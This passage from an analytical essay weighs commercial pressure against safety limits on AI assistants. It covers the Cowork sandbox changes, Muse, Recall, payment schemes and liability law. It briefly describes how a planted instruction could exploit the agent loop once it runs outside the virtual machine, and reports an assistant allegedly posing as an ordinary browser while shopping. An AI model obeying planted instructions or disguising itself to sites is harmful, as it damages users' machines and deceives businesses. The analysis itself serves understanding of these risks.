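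The fee might still be healthier than advertising. Reece argues that social networks funded by advertising always put attention first, which harms privacy and affects what people see for the worse, and that a fee avoids some of this. He also considers the fee potentially dangerous, because privacy matters even more with an assistant. A company paid for completed errands has less reason to keep people scrolling, but more reason to want access to their card, mailbox and calendar.

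Growth can also put pressure on other companies to raise their limits. Osmonbekov reports that demand for shopping through Muse was so high that Zuckerberg had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. Those limits may have had more to do with Stripe's financial risk than with users' safety, and raising them may have been sensible. A limit that a payment company chose for a small service will look too low for a large one, whether it was meant to control financial risk or protect users.

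### Why Anthropic moved parts of Cowork

Anthropic has explained why it weakened part of the isolation in Claude Cowork. The original version ran everything inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, including the agent loop, which sends text to the model and acts on its replies. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't tell the user what had gone wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the computer's main operating system but kept the programs that Claude writes inside the virtual machine.

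Anthropic judges that this had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses those programs can reach. That is right for a badly written photo program, which can still delete only what the user has shared.

The change removes a layer of protection for everything outside the virtual machine. Previously, nothing outside it could grant the assistant an exception, but now a program outside it reads the model's output and decides which requests to send in. If that program has a flaw, a planted instruction might exploit it to act directly on the user's computer. The program is also custom software, like the network filter that failed earlier. The added risk may be small, but it depends on how well Anthropic wrote the program, whereas in the old design the virtual machine would have limited the damage from a mistake in it.

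Anthropic also moved local connectors, which are programs on the user's computer that link Cowork to other software, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the machine tended to break them. Some could not work there at all because they needed to reach something outside it, such as a database.

This second change matters more because a connector outside the virtual machine can generally do whatever the user's own programs can do, while one inside could reach only what the machine could reach. A malicious or faulty connector could now read documents the user never shared with Cowork. Anthropic's judgement of "minimal" impact covers the loop, not the connectors. The company now treats connectors like any other software a user chooses to install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Home users have no administrator, and they may assume that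 anything they add to Cowork gets Cowork's isolation.

| Part of Cowork | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that Claude writes | Inside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine |
| Agent loop | Inside, with no power to grant exceptions | Outside, so a flaw in it could affect the whole computer |
| Local connectors | Inside, apart from those that couldn't work there | Outside, with roughly the access of an installed program |
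| Remote connectors | On another company's servers | No change |

Anthropic might have kept more of the old protection. A small recovery program outside the virtual machine could have reported why a start failed, without running the whole loop there. A sandbox around each connector could have allowed access to only one database. Both would have taken engineering time and given Anthropic more custom software to maintain, so they might not have been better. Anthropic doesn't say whether it considered them.

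### Is commercial pressure the cause?

A company has commercial reasons to fix a product that won't start, but a nonprofit offering Cowork for free would want to fix it too. Users also ask for fewer permission prompts, and approval fatigue gives any provider, commercial or not, a safety reason to agree. Users can also press a provider to reverse a decision, as they did when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

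Some changes that look like loosening also make the product safer. Claude Code showed fewer permission prompts after Anthropic gave it a sandbox, but the sandbox replaced many hasty approvals with a firmer limit.

Usability and profit often lead to the same decision, so the decision alone can't reveal the motive. Other evidence would help to separate them:

| Evidence | Suggests ordinary usability | Suggests commercial pressure |
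|---|---|---|
| Which prompts disappear | Those that users nearly always approve, whatever the subject | Mainly those that interrupt purchases or new connections |
| What replaces them | A sandbox, a cap or a narrower permission | A warning, or nothing |
| Whether users can go back | The stricter setting stays easy to find | The provider removes or buries it |
| Internal records | Tests of whether people catch harmful actions | Sales targets, or objections that managers overruled to meet a date |
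| Response to harm | The provider tightens the limit even if people use the product less | The provider acts only after bad publicity |

The first row offers the clearest test because deleting a file and making a purchase both call for a prompt, and users probably find the two equally annoying. If a provider that earns from sales removed only the purchase prompt, annoyance would be a poor explanation. So far, Meta gives purchases as an example of an action that needs approval. If that changed after the transaction fee took effect, the timing would suggest that the fee influenced the decision.

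Approval fatigue is also a weak explanation for access to notifications, because asking separately about private messages would add only one prompt during set-up. Meta could find out what users want by showing that prompt to a random half of new users. If most refused, the default would have been giving Muse access that most people didn't want. If nearly all accepted, the employee who complained would be an exception, though she would still deserve the choice.

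The best evidence that pressure affected the launch itself comes from Koebler's anonymous source, who said the date took priority over the fixes. The delay in April is the best evidence against this, because Meta gave up months of sales in a growing market. Both could be accurate, since a company may be willing to postpone a product once but much less willing to do so again after it has planned the advertising. A list of the faults Meta knew about on 8 September, with their severity and the names of anyone who recommended waiting, would be stronger evidence than either.

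Even proof of a commercial motive wouldn't show that a change was harmful. The earlier formula for expected harm has no term for motive, and a company that replaces weak prompts with a good sandbox to increase its profits still protects its users. Motive helps predict what a provider will do when safety costs it money and outsiders can't see the difference.

### Recall and the cost of a bad reception

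Zuckerberg has dismissed calls for industry-wide AI safety standards. According to Paul, he argues that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal risk. Microsoft's Recall is a good example for his argument.

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new range of Windows laptops. It would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user could later search for anything they had seen, and it would be on by default. Security researchers who tried early versions found that it stored the text from those pictures in a database that any malicious program running in the user's account could read. An attacker could therefore have obtained a record of months of activity without having to monitor the user during that time.

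Within three weeks, Microsoft had made Recall optional and required users to prove their identity before opening it. It then withdrew Recall from the laptops' June launch. In September 2024 it described a new design, which encrypts the screenshots and handles them in a part of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of Windows. It also added a filter for passwords and card numbers and let users remove the feature. After months of testing with volunteers, Microsoft released Recall generally in April 2025, in a version that saves nothing until the user turns it on.

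Criticism therefore led Microsoft to switch Recall from on by default to opt-in and to delay the heavily advertised feature by about ten months. Microsoft had strong reasons to listen, because many of its customers are companies whose security staff can refuse a product. Researchers could also test Recall on their own machines, whereas much of Muse runs in Meta's data centres.

Even after the redesign, Signal began in May 2025 to block Windows by default from taking screenshots of its chats. It used a feature meant for copyrighted films because Microsoft had given app makers no better way to opt out. A user's decision to turn on Recall also affects the people who write to them. Muse's access to Signal raised the same problem, and Muse could send messages as well as read the screen.

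### Models that companies hold back

A provider can also refuse to sell its most capable model. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The decision cost it sales in a competitive market, which is some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a provider releases.

Anthropic describes the restriction as temporary. It expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards improve and other organisations repair their critical systems. It also writes that the benefits lost by not deploying a useful model grow until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided the product can be made safe. That reasoning may be sound, but a company can easily measure the sales it loses by waiting and can only guess at the size of an accident that hasn't happened.

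Withholding a model doesn't strengthen the limits on assistants already on sale. A weaker model with access to a mailbox can still delete the wrong emails, and a company that gives up sales of one product may become more eager to expand another.

### Platforms, shops and payment companies

The operating system also limits what an assistant on a phone or laptop can do, whatever its maker allows, so Apple or Google can block a type of access for every assistant on its system at once. Paul reports that in November, after Aten complained about Muse, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how assistants use their data. Apple acted even though Meta disputed the complaint. Apple sells privacy as a feature of its own products, so in this case competition tightened a limit.

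Some banks and retailers block assistants completely, and the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant in its Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site while posing as an ordinary browser. Other retailers have chosen to cooperate, and TMTPost lists Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Gap among those that Meta connected to Muse.

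Companies that block assistants are protecting their own interests, which only partly match the user's. A bank that blocks an assistant prevents some theft, but a shop may mainly want people to keep seeing its advertisements, and a restaurant service wants to stop automated customers from taking every table. Blocking can also backfire if users respond by giving the assistant their password and a browser, which gives it broader access than a limited connector would.

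Payment companies have a more direct interest in safety because they often pay for fraud. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, accepts only assistants that have registered and passed its checks. It gives each assistant its own substitute card number, so a bank can tell the assistant's purchases from the cardholder's. Visa announced a similar scheme the same month. These rules make it easier to stop a stolen number or an unknown program, but they don't establish whether the user wanted what the assistant bought.

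### Who pays when the assistant causes harm

Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, according to Paul. If courts always enforced such terms, a provider could loosen a limit and leave its customers to bear the losses. Consumer and liability law restricts how far providers can shift losses this way, but the protection varies by jurisdiction and type of loss.

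In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promised to ask before every purchase and then didn't would be an obvious target. Individuals can't sue under the federal law that bans these practices, but many states have similar laws they can use. State law also makes companies liable for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Product liability rarely covers purely financial losses, so it would be little help to someone whose assistant bought the wrong ticket.

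Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. So a Californian in Andrew's position couldn't answer the stranger who lost a place in the gym class by saying that the assistant had decided to cancel it. Users and providers can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

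The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. It also covers the destruction of data, which earlier European rules did not clearly do, and a company can't remove this liability in its terms of service. Whether it would help depends on what the assistant damaged:

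| Harm | Could the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective assistant deletes a family's photos | Yes, as loss of personal data files |
| It deletes a professor's lecture notes | Probably not, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
| It sells a keyboard too cheaply | No, because the loss is only financial |
| It gives a stranger the user's address | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

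Other European rules fill some of these gaps. Data protection law lets people claim compensation for a privacy breach, including for distress. Consumer law requires digital services to work as promised, even when people provide personal data instead of money, so a free assistant isn't exempt. Unfair terms in a consumer contract don't bind the consumer. But in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

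In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and unfair terms don't bind consumers there either. If digital content damages a user's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the provider must repair the damage or pay compensation. The main law on defective products dates from 1987, and it is uncertain whether it covers software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began reviewing that law in 2025. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

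A fine of that size could outweigh the income from a risky default, but a single user's claim usually can't. In the earlier example of 5 million users, the average failure cost $200, which is less than most people would spend on a lawyer. The user would also have to show what the assistant did and why, and the provider may hold the only complete record. Regulators and group lawsuits can combine thousands of small losses, but only if enough people notice a loss and trace it to the assistant.
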